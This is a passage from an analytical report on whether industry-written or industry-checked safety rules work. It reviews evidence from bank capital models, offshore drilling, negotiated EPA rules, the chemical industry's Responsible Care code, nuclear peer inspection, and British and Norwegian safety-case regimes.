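Behn and colleagues calculate that the banks would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital, or 76% more, if the formula had used actual default rates. The estimate covers only the part of the loans that collateral did not secure. The rule therefore required about 57% of the capital that it would have required with accurate estimates. Banks that fully complied held less capital than they would have by meeting only 60% of an accurate requirement, so better compliance could hardly have made up for such a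 weak rule.

The researchers stress that they did not find outright fraud. Banks did not cut their estimates when an existing loan moved to the new system. The error was greater for loans banks made after the reform than for loans they had made just before it. One explanation they offer is that banks stopped entering bad news that is hard to verify into their models, such as doubts about a company's managers. A supervisor who examined only the model would not detect this. Many banks also had more than 100 models with thousands of parameters, far more than a supervisor could easily check.

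The argument for using the banks' knowledge had some merit, because the approved models were slightly better than the unapproved ones at identifying which borrowers would default. The banks' expertise improved the rule's ranking of risks, but their incentives made it too lenient overall. The better-law and weaker-law mechanisms can therefore both operate in the same rule.

The 76% figure can't be carried over to chemical plants or oil rigs, because banks face different incentives. A low risk estimate immediately reduces the capital a bank must hold, the losses are financial, and governments often rescue large banks. A plant manager who underestimates a risk may be hurt in the accident. But errors are easier to detect in banking. Thousands of companies borrow from banks and some default every year, so supervisors can compare predictions with results. Nobody can do that for an explosion estimated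 to happen once in 10,000 years at a refinery. If approved estimates could stay too low for five years in banking, similar errors in a plant's hazard analysis could last much longer without anyone noticing.

### Drilling standards from the industry's lobbyist

On April 20, 2010, oil and gas burst out of BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico and exploded, killing 11 workers on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig and causing the largest oil spill in American waters. President Obama appointed a commission to investigate. *Changing Business as Usual* (National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, 2011) examined how the oil industry had influenced its own safety rules.

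The American Petroleum Institute (API) is both the oil industry's main technical standard-setter and its principal lobbyist. The Interior Department had long adopted API standards as federal regulations, which made text written by the industry legally binding.

The commission accepted that API had great technical expertise but concluded that its lobbying made it an unreliable source of safety standards. Industry officials told the commission that the standards had suffered. One said they increasingly reflected the "lowest common denominator", which almost every operator could easily meet, instead of the industry's best practice. Near-perfect compliance with such standards would mean little, as it did under the whaling treaties.

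Some of the most important rules did not exist. Crews seal a well with cement to keep oil and gas out, but no meaningful federal rules covered how to cement a well or test the cement. At Macondo, the contractor Halliburton supplied cement that had repeatedly failed the company's own laboratory tests. There was also no rule on negative-pressure tests, in which a crew lowers the pressure inside the well to see whether oil or gas leaks in. Companies could get these steps badly wrong without breaking a specific rule, so a count of violations would have missed the danger.

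For years, API also led the industry's resistance to a government requirement that every offshore company have a complete safety management system. It opposed changes to accident reporting that would have helped regulators identify risks. The Interior Department announced the safety management rule only in September 2010, five months after the disaster. As with the drug regulations Braithwaite described, the realistic alternative to industry's text may have been government rules weakened by industry lobbying.

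Between 2004 and 2009, offshore workers were more than four times as likely to die per hour worked in American waters as in European ones, although many of the same companies operated in both. The commission argued from this that regulation and company culture mattered more than the inherent dangers of drilling. But the comparison does not show that industry-written rules were to blame, because British regulators required each operator to write its own safety case, which gave companies a large role in the rules there too.

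API rejected the commission's criticism. In *Presidential Commission Fails to Recognize Safety Improvements* (Van Ryan, 2011), API director Erik Milito accused the commission of "casting doubt on an entire industry based on its review of a single incident". He had a point, because one disaster can't show how well hundreds of standards work. The claim about the lowest common denominator also rests on what industry officials said, and the commission did not compare API's standards with an independent benchmark. But the rules on cementing and pressure testing were missing regardless of how rarely wells blow out, and the higher American death rate is based on several years of data from many companies.

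The commission's proposals included a role for the industry's expertise. According to Safety+Health's *Blame to go around*, the commission recommended that a new independent agency oversee offshore safety and that an industry safety institute supplement the agency's work. Such an institute could draw on drilling engineers' knowledge without having to lobby for their employers.

### Negotiated rules and the lawsuits that followed

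Negotiated rulemaking is meant to control industry's influence by giving other groups seats on the drafting committee. The members trade concessions until they have what the Congressional Research Service's *Negotiated Rulemaking* calls a "mutually acceptable" draft. Supporters promised that this would produce rules faster and with fewer lawsuits, because people would not fight a rule they had agreed to. A Clinton administration review reported that negotiation had cut the share of Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rules that went to court from 80% to 20%.

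Coglianese (1997), in *Assessing Consensus*, checked these claims against all 35 negotiated rules that federal agencies had completed by the end of 1996. Agencies had abandoned another 13 negotiations. The EPA's 12 negotiated rules took an average of 2.8 years, compared with 3.0 years for a group of its ordinary rules. That difference disappears if three unfinished negotiations are counted. An earlier study had found that negotiated rules took 11 months less, but it covered only four, which turned out to be unusually quick. The negotiated standards for leaking valves and pumps in chemical plants took five years, partly because Congress changed the law in the meantime.

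Opponents challenged six of the EPA's 12 negotiated rules in court, a higher rate than Coglianese found for EPA rules overall. With only 12 rules, two fewer challenges would have cut the rate from a half to a third. The EPA might also have picked more contentious rules to negotiate, although Coglianese considered this and thought his comparison was fair. At the least, negotiation did not bring the large drop in lawsuits that its supporters had reported.

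Some of the challenges came from people who had not taken part in the negotiations, but others came from the industry that had. Representatives of the oil industry helped negotiate a rule on cleaner gasoline, and one report called the agreement "nearly litigation-proof". But within ten days of the final rule's publication, the American Petroleum Institute and Texaco went to court over a provision that would make each refiner's baseline standards public.

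Jody Freeman and Laura Langbein replied in *Regulatory Negotiation and the Legitimacy Benefit* (2000) that time and lawsuits are the wrong tests. In interviews with participants in negotiated and ordinary EPA rulemakings, those who had negotiated were more satisfied with the process and the rule, and said they had learned more. This supports the idea that having a say makes rules more acceptable. But satisfaction is an attitude, and in the studies of nursing homes and Australian businesses, better attitudes did not reliably bring better compliance. Firms may also be satisfied because a rule requires little of them.

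Lawsuits are an equally imperfect measure of resistance. A firm that sues is resisting openly and legally and may obey the rule while the case continues, whereas a firm that cheats has good reason to stay out of court. Coglianese himself notes that firms and agencies can sue each other and still cooperate. The lawsuits are evidence against the narrow claim that people who negotiate a rule will accept it, but they don't measure how many firms later evaded it.

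An agreement with a stricter limit may not be stricter in practice. In 1991, the EPA proposed that a coal-fired power plant near the Grand Canyon cut its sulfur emissions by 70%, averaged over 30 days. After two months of talks, the plant's owners and environmental groups agreed on a 90% cut, averaged over a year. The plant would emit less in total, but it could emit heavily for some weeks if it made up for them later. That trade may be good for reducing haze, but it would be bad for controlling leaks of explosive gas, because a single day's leak can destroy a plant.

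### The regulator's need for industry's knowledge

Critics of industry involvement fear that firms will capture the agency. Defenders answer that firms know more about their own operations, so an agency that shuts them out will write bad rules. The Vietnamese case supports both sides. The national worker safety bureau had seven full-time employees and three interns, and the committee that drafted the chemical regulation had no chemist, so the regulators clearly needed help. But a committee that doesn't know which extinguisher puts out a solvent fire can't easily tell whether 15 meters is a safe distance for welding. An agency that needs more help from industry is therefore more likely to accept self-serving advice.

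Firms' advice would be one-sided even if all of it were true. Firms have reason to report mistakes in the rules that cost them money, such as a requirement for useless extinguishers. They have much less reason to point out that a rule is too lax or that no rule covers cement testing. An agency that corrects every error firms report, but finds none on its own, will therefore tend to end up with weaker rules.

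It also matters which firms the agency consults. Malesky and Taussig argue that consulting many different firms protects against capture, because their interests conflict and officials learn from the disagreements. The extinguisher mistake supports their argument, since officials had visited only two large companies before writing the draft. Broad consultation helps less when every firm would save money from the same concession. Many of the small firms in Vietnam, for example, asked for exemptions because of cost. The opposing view then has to come from outside the firms, such as from the agency's own experts or the union representatives Ayres and Braithwaite wanted to include.

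The claim that industry input improves compliance enough to make up for weaker rules is therefore unproven, and the German banks are a clear case against it. Input seems most likely to improve a rule when the rule's flaws hurt firms as well as the people it protects, and most likely to weaken it when a laxer rule would save every firm money and the regulator can't check what firms say. Many high-hazard industries at least partly fit the second description, because safety is expensive and the hazards are highly technical.

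### How to tell better law from weaker law

Researchers could distinguish the two mechanisms by comparing harm at firms that fully obey the old rule with harm at firms that fully obey the new one. Industry input has improved the rule if harm is no higher under the new one and more firms comply. If harm is higher, the rule is weaker, even if more firms comply. The bank study came close to this test by comparing estimates that supervisors had approved with actual defaults.

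Major accidents are too rare for such a comparison, but independent specialists can judge the text of the rules. They could estimate, without knowing who had asked for the changes, how much risk would remain under each version if every firm obeyed it. The chemical safety consultants in Vietnam did a simple form of this when they rated each clause as more or less safe.

Researchers can also count warning signs that are more common than disasters. Companies reported 79 losses of well control in the Gulf of Mexico between 1996 and 2009, enough to compare periods or groups of operators. Such counts are useful only if companies must report every incident and can't decide what qualifies. The reporting rules therefore need particular protection from industry influence, because a firm that can weaken them can hide the effects of weakening other safety rules.

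## Industry codes with and without sanctions: the chemical industry's record

Chemical companies in the United States must report their toxic emissions and serious accidents to the government, whether or not they follow an industry safety code. Researchers have used these reports to test Responsible Care, the code the industry's main trade association adopted in 1989. Many chemical companies never joined the program, so researchers can compare them with members. This comparison is harder in most other concentrated industries, where nearly every firm joins such a program at about the same time.

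Responsible Care is voluntary self-regulation, with no public penalty for breaking its code. Members and non-members must obey the same laws, so comparing them shows what an industry's own code adds to the law, but not whether a code could replace it. If firms followed rules simply because their industry wrote them, members should have done better than non-members even without sanctions.

### A code written after Bhopal

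In December 1984, poisonous gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. The disaster damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* reports that the share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In polls, only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished between chemical companies. A company with a good safety record therefore couldn't restore its reputation alone.

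The Chemical Manufacturers Association, now the American Chemistry Council, responded by making Responsible Care a condition of membership. The association's roughly 180 members produced most of the industry's output. The program began with ten guiding principles and six codes, which together listed more than 100 management practices. The codes covered emergency response and relations with neighbors, pollution, process safety, employees' health, distribution, and the safety of products after sale.

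The codes specified what companies had to manage but not how much they had to improve. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without giving an amount. A company could comply by phasing out a toxic solvent or by using less paper in its offices. The rule was so lax that a company could follow it fully while its toxic emissions barely changed.

Each company set its own targets, graded its own progress and sent the association an annual report signed by its chief executive. The association said it would expel companies that persistently ignored the code, but it did not expel any. One board member described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association was lenient partly because antitrust law limits how far competitors can punish each other.

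The association relied on peer pressure instead. Chief executives met regularly, and those from leading companies could embarrass the ones who had fallen behind. Workshops also let companies copy each other's methods. But most of the managers who had to follow the codes had not written them, so they were unlikely to feel much of the commitment that Braithwaite expected from people who write their own rules.

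### A reputation that companies share

A vice president of Dow Chemical recalled learning from Bhopal that Dow could have the best record in the world and still suffer "if another company had an accident". In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King used share prices to measure this harm. They identified 92 accidents between 1980 and 2000 that injured or killed someone at a chemical plant or refinery, leaving out Bhopal because it was so extreme. They looked at how the shares of other chemical companies moved over the five days after each accident.

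Before Bhopal, an accident at one company reduced the share prices of others in the same line of business by about 0.3% on average. In the five years after Bhopal, the average loss was about 1.1%. After Responsible Care began, the loss was negligible.

Some evidence suggests that the program itself made the difference, although other things also changed around 1990. Before it began, an accident at a member of the association hurt other companies' shares by about 0.8 percentage points more than an accident elsewhere. That gap disappeared afterwards. Barnett and King also checked whether investors had started to forget Bhopal, and found no sign of it.

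However, the fact that investors were calmer doesn't show that the plants were safer. The association spent millions of dollars on advertising, members gave thousands of plant tours, and companies helped each other respond to accidents. Barnett and King think the program worked mainly by giving people more information about its members. Non-members' shares gained as much protection as members' did, so a company could benefit without following the code.

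A shared reputation gives companies a reason to cooperate, but they are protecting the reputation itself. King and Lenox contrast this with fishing, where taking too many fish leaves fewer to catch later, even if nobody finds out. Pollution hurts the chemical companies' shared reputation only if the public notices and minds, so their association can protect that reputation by changing what people think.

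### Members did not clean up faster

King and Lenox tested whether members also reduced their pollution. They used the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal database of the emissions that plants report, to follow 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by how dangerous it is, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business.

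The companies that joined were dirtier than others in the same line of business, and from 1990 to 1996 they improved more slowly than non-members. The difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between companies, but this second method depends on the few companies that joined or left during those years. King and Lenox found no sign with either method that membership had sped up improvement.

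The industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the decade. Members improved at about the same rate after adopting the code as before, while the rest of the industry began to improve faster. Someone who looked only at members would have seen a large improvement after adoption and might have credited the code. 3E's *The American Chemistry Council Reports Banner Year for Responsible Care Program* credits the program with lower injury rates and lower emissions of some pollutants in 2023, but these declines among members also can't show what would have happened without it.

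### Companies that choose to join

Companies choose whether to join Responsible Care, so members may differ from non-members from the start. This self-selection could bias the results in either direction. The program will look more effective than it is if companies that were already planning to clean up join for the publicity, and less effective if those with the worst pollution problems join to get help.

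One solution is to use an instrumental variable, which is something that affects whether a company joins but has no other effect on the plant being studied. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, give the example of a company like Dow with plants in New Jersey and Louisiana. Suppose officials in New Jersey press Dow to clean up its plant there. Dow then has to pay for some improvements anyway, so joining Responsible Care costs it less. If it joins, its Louisiana plant joins too, for reasons unrelated to Louisiana. Researchers can then compare plants like this one with similar plants whose owners had no such reason to join.

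For single-plant companies, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger had to use other instruments, such as whether the company belonged to the trade association before Responsible Care existed.

An early version of their study, covering 2,735 plants, found that membership did not reduce pollution relative to a plant's size, and in some analyses increased toxic air pollution by 7 to 9%. The final version covered 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies between 1988 and 2001, and found that membership increased a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. The average plant was cutting its pollution by about 4% a year, so the increase equaled roughly four years of reductions.

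The Dow example also shows how the method could give misleading results. If Dow's engineers developed a cleaner process in New Jersey and then used it in Louisiana, the program would get credit for their work. That error would favor the program, so it can't explain why members polluted more. But if Dow moved its dirtiest production from New Jersey to Louisiana, the program would look worse than it was. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger assumed that plants did not affect each other in these ways, and used statistical tests to check their instruments.

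The size of the increase is uncertain because it changed so much between versions of the study. The finding that membership did not reduce pollution is more secure, because two teams reached it with different methods. King and Lenox suggest that a code without sanctions could make things worse because membership makes careless companies look like careful ones, which can protect them from pressure from activists and officials.

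### Fewer accidents, but an uncertain number

The same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, reached a more favorable result when they studied accidents. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, they examined 2,963 plants owned by 1,867 companies between 1988 and 2001 and counted 304 accidents that killed at least one worker or put at least three in the hospital.

Members' plants had 1.59 of these accidents per 100 plants a year, compared with 1.12 at other plants. But members also tended to own larger and more hazardous plants. To deal with self-selection, the researchers used the share of a company's toxic emissions that federal law already required it to control strictly. A company with a large share had to install expensive equipment anyway, so Responsible Care's pollution code added little to its costs. The researchers argued that this equipment does not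 affect accidents, because it burns or absorbs pollutants as they leave the plant and does not keep a tank from exploding.

The table shows their estimates for members' plants, in accidents per 100 plants a year.

| Type of accident | Without the program | With the program | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All serious accidents | 4.31 | 1.32 | 2.99 |
| Accidents involving process safety or breaches related to the codes | 6.70 | 0.95 | 5.75 |
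| Fatal accidents | 1.10 | 0.50 | 0.60 (could be chance) |

The first row implies that Responsible Care prevented 69% of serious accidents at members' plants, which would be remarkable for a code without sanctions. There are good reasons to doubt the figure. The first two reductions are statistically significant only at the 10% level, and the estimates imply that, without the program, members' plants would have had almost four times as many accidents as non-members' plants.

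The second row is even harder to believe. The estimated rate without the program is 6.70 for accidents involving process safety or the codes but 4.31 for all serious accidents, which is impossible because the first group is a subset of the second. The program may still have had an effect, but this method could not measure it precisely. When the researchers instead matched members' plants with similar plants outside the program, they estimated a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants.

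Any benefit may also have been temporary. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, applied a similar method to accidents between 1995 and 2010 and found no significant difference between members and non-members. They suggest that the program may have helped only in its early years, or that the rest of the industry caught up. They also found that the share of emissions under strict control did not predict membership in this later period, which raises further doubts about using that share as an instrument.

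### Why a code might prevent accidents but not pollution

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran attribute the difference between their two results to companies' incentives. An accident costs a company money through damage, legal claims and higher insurance premiums. Managers can often prevent accidents by focusing more on safety, and workers will help because they are the ones hurt. Cutting emissions usually requires expensive new equipment, and the company may gain nothing from it, since the law doesn't limit some of the pollutants it has to report.

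Share prices support the first part of this explanation. In Barnett and King's data, the company responsible for an average accident lost about 1.4% of its market value within five days, and a further 2.6% if an employee died.

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran argue that companies may need a code even if preventing accidents saves them money, because senior managers overlook savings when they are busy with other things. Responsible Care made chief executives sign a safety report every year and discuss it with their peers, which may have drawn their attention to those savings. This is plausible, but neither of their studies tested it. The two studies also used different instruments, so some of the contrast may come from the methods.

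If the explanation is right, it limits what an industry code can do about catastrophic risks. The accident study counted injuries to workers, which a company has several reasons to prevent. It did not measure harm to people outside the plant, and emissions are the better guide to how companies treat harm that falls mostly on others. A disaster on the scale of Bhopal would fall between worker injuries and emissions, because it would hurt the company badly but the victims could lose far more than the company could pay.

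### What outside certification changed

Critics doubted from the start that companies would assess themselves honestly. In 1992, a public-interest group phoned 192 plants in the program and asked nine questions about safety and environmental policies that members had promised to make public. According to Li and colleagues, only 58% of the plants responded, and 17% of those answered every question. The association introduced reviews by other companies in 1996, but the reviewers did not check whether plants obeyed the law. When the public-interest group repeated its test in 1998, only a quarter of plants were willing and able to provide the information.

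In 2002, the association decided to require certification by independent auditors. The requirement took effect in 2005, and every member had to obtain a certificate by the end of 2007 and renew it every three years.

Researchers tested the effect of certification by checking whether accidents and emissions fell more among members than non-members after 2005. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants between 1996 and 2010. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, found no clear effect on emissions at 821 plants over the same years. An unpublished version of the emissions study had found that certification reduced pollution, but the published version did not.

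The accident result is weaker evidence than it may seem, because serious accidents are rare. The 2014 version of the study included only 150 accidents in 16 years, 55 of them at members' plants. Its main estimate of the effect was close to zero, but the margin of error ran from about 0.4 fewer accidents per 100 plants a year to about 0.6 more. Members' plants had about 0.8 accidents per 100 to begin with, so certification could have halved their accident rate without the researchers being able to detect it.

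Certification might also have had little effect because the original pollution code never said how much a company had to cut, and an auditor can only check what a code requires. If a company has a plan to reduce waste and reviews it every year, the auditor can certify its management system even if its emissions stay the same. Auditors may also be lenient with companies that choose and pay them, as they were in Gujarat.

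Certification also left punishment to the association. An auditor could find a company ignoring the code, but the association's strongest penalty was still expulsion, which it had never used. The nuclear industry's peer-inspection body, by contrast, can pass its findings to a government regulator that has the power to shut down a plant.

### When companies keep a promise to police themselves

Some companies do keep such promises, and government inspectors seem to influence which ones. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied American industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. They asked which plants kept commitments to find and correct their own violations.

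Plants were more likely to keep their commitment when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and when they had made it without an explicit threat of punishment. Short and Toffel take the second finding to suggest that threats can undermine a company's own motives for complying. Another possibility is that regulators threatened the companies that were least willing to change. Either way, the findings fit the lower levels of Braithwaite's pyramid, where inspectors keep a close watch but start with persuasion.

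Plants with poor compliance records were much less likely to follow through. This is a serious limitation, because they are the plants regulators most need to change. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can add to ordinary enforcement but can't replace it.

Joining an industry code may nevertheless lead regulators to pay a company less attention. Li and Khanna (2018), in *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?*, found that Responsible Care members had fewer planned workplace-safety inspections than non-members, and that these inspections may have been more lenient. Members were about as likely as non-members to have some kind of inspection, but planned inspections can help regulators find a danger before it hurts anyone, while the other kinds usually follow an accident or a complaint.

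## Safety cases, approved plans and peer inspection in nuclear power, offshore oil, mining and aviation

In nuclear power, offshore oil, mining and aviation, governments can shut down a reactor, a platform or a mine, or ground an aircraft, whereas companies that broke the chemical industry's code faced no public penalty. These four industries also come closest to Braithwaite's scheme, because companies write many of their own safety rules or check their own compliance. They are the best available test of the fourth premise, that co-design still works where one firm's evasion can cause a disaster. But the evidence is mostly accident investigations and industry-wide trends, because disasters are rare and researchers can seldom compare similar firms under different rules.

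| Arrangement | Who writes the detailed rules | Who checks | What the government can punish |
|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear peer inspection | An industry institute, with the utilities' help | The institute and staff from other utilities | Breaches of separate federal rules |
| British offshore safety case | Each operator, with the regulator's acceptance | The operator and the regulator | Operating without an accepted safety case |
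| Norwegian offshore regulation | The state sets goals, and companies choose how to meet them | The company and the regulator | Breaches of the regulations |
| US mine plans | Each mine operator, with the regulator's approval | The operator's examiners and federal inspectors | Breaches of the plan or of federal standards |
| US aircraft certification | The federal government | Often the manufacturer's own employees | Breaches of federal rules, and deceiving the regulator |

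### Nuclear plants that inspect each other

After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979, American nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect their plants. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) traces INPO to a recommendation by a panel that President Carter set up. But one of INPO's founders told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission that many in the industry had seen the need for it within weeks of the accident. He added that the industry had equated compliance with regulations with safety.

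The NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* says the utilities help develop INPO's standards and commit to meeting them. For example, an industry advisory group worked with INPO staff to write INPO's *Principles for a Strong Nuclear Safety Culture*. INPO makes the final decision, according to an INPO presentation published by CSIS, a Washington think tank. The standards aim for excellence and supplement the NRC's rules, so a lax INPO standard would not lower the legal requirements.

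INPO's inspection teams include experienced staff from other utilities, who know where a plant's problems are likely to be. The teams give each plant a confidential rating, which INPO shares with the utilities' chief executives. The executives all attend INPO's annual conference, so one whose plant does badly has to face others who know about it. Responsible Care also relied on pressure among chief executives, but for years its members graded themselves.

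Nuclear utilities share a reputation, as chemical companies do, but they also have a financial interest in each other's safety. The Price-Anderson Act, a federal law, requires every reactor owner to contribute if an accident at one plant causes more damage than that plant's own insurance covers. Jack Devanney, a harsh critic of the NRC, argues that this makes the utilities each other's insurers. He also says that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance.

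Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* describes INPO as a surprising success for self-regulation, but emphasizes that INPO's influence depended on the NRC's backing. The case of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania illustrates this dependence.

In December 1984, INPO found "clear evidence of declining performance" at Peach Bottom and called the problems longstanding, according to the *Peach Bottom Chronology* compiled by the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert. The next year, an NRC inspector saw an operator dozing at the controls, but the NRC did not cite the plant for a violation. The NRC ordered the plant to shut down in March 1987, after it learned that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sharply criticized the owner's senior management, and the company's president and chairman left in 1988.

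INPO recognized the decline more than two years before the shutdown but could not get the company to fix the plant. Its findings were confidential, so people living nearby did not know about them. Peer pressure had its clearest effect after the government had closed the plant, when INPO's criticism helped to remove the people in charge.

American reactors have had far fewer emergency shutdowns since the early 1980s, and none has had an accident as serious as Three Mile Island. It is hard to say how much of this is due to INPO. Every utility that runs a nuclear plant joined, so researchers can't compare members with non-members as they did with chemical companies. The NRC also tightened its rules after the accident, and operators learned from experience.

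### The British safety case

Before 1988, the British government wrote detailed safety rules for offshore platforms, some of which came from 1930s license clauses for onshore drilling. Acheampong, Phimister and Kemp say in *What Difference has the Cullen Report made?* that these rules encouraged companies to focus on compliance and gave them little reason to study the dangers of their own platforms. In July 1988, after maintenance work, hydrocarbons leaked from a pump on the Piper Alpha platform and exploded, killing 167 people.

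Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, made 106 recommendations. The government adopted his main one in 1992 by requiring the operator of every offshore installation to write a safety case. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) assesses each one, and the UK government says that operating an installation without an accepted safety case is an offense.

The operator must identify what could cause a major accident and show that it has made the risk "as low as reasonably practicable". This means adopting each further precaution unless its cost would be grossly out of proportion to its benefit. Operators and regulators can easily disagree about when that is the case, and HSE has increasingly used good industry practice as the test. This gives the industry some influence over how strict the rule is, even though HSE can reject a weak safety case.

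HSE had accepted 225 safety cases for existing installations by November 1995 and had refused none, but Oil & Gas Journal's *U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges* reports that HSE accepted many of them only after operators had committed to major improvements. HSE apparently used the threat of a veto to get these improvements, as Braithwaite's scheme intended.

HSE's parent body estimated in 1995, using figures from a sample of the operating companies, that the new regime had reduced the average risk to an individual worker by about 70%. The German banks also gave regulators their own risk estimates, which turned out to be much too low. Oil companies had a similar reason to give low estimates, which would help show that they had done enough.

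### Whether safety cases reduced accidents

The accident record seems to favor safety cases. In *The Cost-Benefit Hurdle for Safety Case Regulation*, the sociologist Andrew Hopkins (2013) cites a calculation by Robin Pitblado, a risk expert at the consulting firm DNV. In the eight years from 1980, the North Sea had two disasters with very large loss of life, Piper Alpha and the capsizing of the Norwegian rig Alexander Kielland, which killed 123 people. At that rate, about six more would have happened in the next 25 years, but none did.

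Both Pitblado and Hopkins, who supports safety cases, warn that these numbers are too small to prove anything. If the risk had stayed the same throughout the 33 years, the chance that two randomly timed disasters would both fall in the first eight would be (8/33)², or about 6%. Even that figure overstates the evidence for an improvement, because Pitblado's eight years start with one disaster and end with the other.

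When the European Commission proposed similar rules for the whole European Union in 2011, it went further, estimating that safety cases had halved the risk of major accidents in Britain. It based this estimate on a halving of injury and death rates among workers. Hopkins calls the inference unjustified. Most injuries come from ordinary hazards such as falls, and companies have often had very low injury rates right up to a major accident.

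Leaks of oil and gas are a better measure because they can lead to explosions like the one on Piper Alpha and are frequent enough to count. Companies reported 4,294 leaks in British waters between 1992 and 2012. The annual number of major leaks fell from about 19 in the late 1990s to about four by 2011–12.

Acheampong and his co-authors tested whether this could be due to changes in the installations, such as their age, location or water depth. After adjusting for these, they found that leaks of all sizes fell by 3.2% a year from 1995 to 2011, or about 40% in total. But when they also adjusted for the oil price, the annual fall was 0.8% in one version of their model and 5.1% in another, and neither figure was statistically significant.

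The timing also makes it harder to credit the 1992 regulations with the drop in leaks. The yearly leak estimates barely changed between 1995 and 2004 and were about 40% lower by 2008. The estimate for 2011 is nearly five times the 1995 level, which probably reflects a problem with the data. Safety cases may have taken a decade to reduce leaks, or something else may have reduced them. The study has no data from before the regime and no comparison with installations outside it.

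Hopkins also compares American waters with Norwegian ones, where companies follow what is essentially a safety case system. Between 2007 and 2009, fires, collisions, losses of well control and deaths were all less common in Norway, relative to the size of the industry. Yet companies reported about twice as many injuries there. Norwegian workers may report more of their injuries. If so, a regulator who judged safety by injury reports would have wrongly ranked American waters as safer.

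Nancy Leveson, a system safety expert at MIT, is the best-known critic of safety cases. She wrote in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that some industries that had adopted them, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. Peter Wilkinson, who had helped develop the British regime at HSE, replied in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* that she gave no source for this and that North Sea data did not support it. His data began only in the late 1990s, so they could not show what changed when the regime started. Offshore drilling is also more dangerous than most work, so a high accident rate is weak evidence of whether safety cases made it safer or more dangerous.

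Leveson's other main concern is that people who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. Her main example is the loss of a British military Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* reports that the official inquiry blamed the use of safety cases for a "culture of paper safety". Wilkinson accepts that this bias is a danger and says it is why a strong regulator has to challenge every safety case. He thinks the Nimrod safety case was so badly flawed that little can be learned from it about the method itself.

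The best evidence for safety cases concerns how companies think about hazards. Wilkinson cites a 2003 review for HSE, which found that some companies had never examined their operations systematically until they wrote a safety case. This would be an example of the better-law mechanism, because a company that discovers a hazard can write a rule for it. In a later review, most of the companies, safety representatives and regulators who responded told the UK government that safety cases were the best way to control major hazards. However, people who have worked with a system for years may be biased in its favor.

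Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who research safety cases, say there is still little empirical evidence of their benefits. Even a clear fall in accidents after 1992 would not have shown that writing their own safety cases made companies safer, because the companies had a new regulator as well as new rules. On Cullen's advice, the government had moved responsibility for offshore safety from its Department of Energy to HSE.

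### Norway's seat for the unions

Norway's system is close to the tripartism that Ayres and Braithwaite recommended, with unions as the third party. It took shape after several accidents, including the 1977 blowout on the Bravo platform and the 1980 loss of the Alexander Kielland. Until 1985, inspectors worked through checklists and the government approved what companies did. Since then, regulations have mostly set goals and made each company responsible for controlling its own compliance. Companies can meet the goals by following industry standards listed in guidelines, or they can choose another method.

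Unions, employers and the regulator discuss new regulations in a forum that has existed since 1986. Employees at each workplace also elect a safety representative, who can stop work that puts lives in immediate danger. This gives workers more power than a right to complain, which Ayres and Braithwaite thought was too weak.

The system came under strain around 2000, after a period of heavy cost-cutting. Companies said safety had never been better, while unions said it had got worse. After hearing from both, the regulator sided with the unions and reported that breaking regulations had become normal practice.

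The parties responded by agreeing on how to measure risk. Norwegian researchers helped develop an annual survey, which the regulator now runs, of near misses, incidents and the dangers workers perceive. Preben Lindøe, in a chapter for Le Coze and Journé, says that being involved helped all the parties accept the results. Their involvement also made it harder for the companies to dismiss a problem by not counting it as an incident, as American oil companies could if they controlled the definition.

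The regulator avoids telling companies how to solve a problem, because it would then share responsibility for the solution. Ulla Forseth, in another chapter of the same book, reports that some managers wanted to discuss problems informally, without inspectors raising them at a later audit. A safety representative also told her about "window dressing" before the regulator's visits, and Forseth suggests that companies sometimes resisted by delaying their answers or withholding documents.

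Dialogue influences companies only if the regulator is willing to use stronger measures. In 2017, the regulator stopped production on Goliat, a platform in the Barents Sea, because electrical problems created a risk of a major accident. But unions complained that the regulator was generally too lenient. Norway's Auditor General investigated in 2018–19 and agreed that it was too reluctant to use strong sanctions, but did not recommend abandoning dialogue. Officials told Forseth that dialogue had led some companies to exceed the legal minimum, but nobody has measured how often this happens or whether an ordinary inspectorate would have achieved the same.

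### Upper Big Branch

American mine operators were still writing their own ventilation and roof plans decades after Braithwaite studied them. On April 5, 2010, an explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners, the most in any American coal mine disaster in 40 years. A Massey Energy subsidiary ran the mine. To investigate the explosion, the federal Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) interviewed 269 people and reviewed about 88,000 pages of documents.

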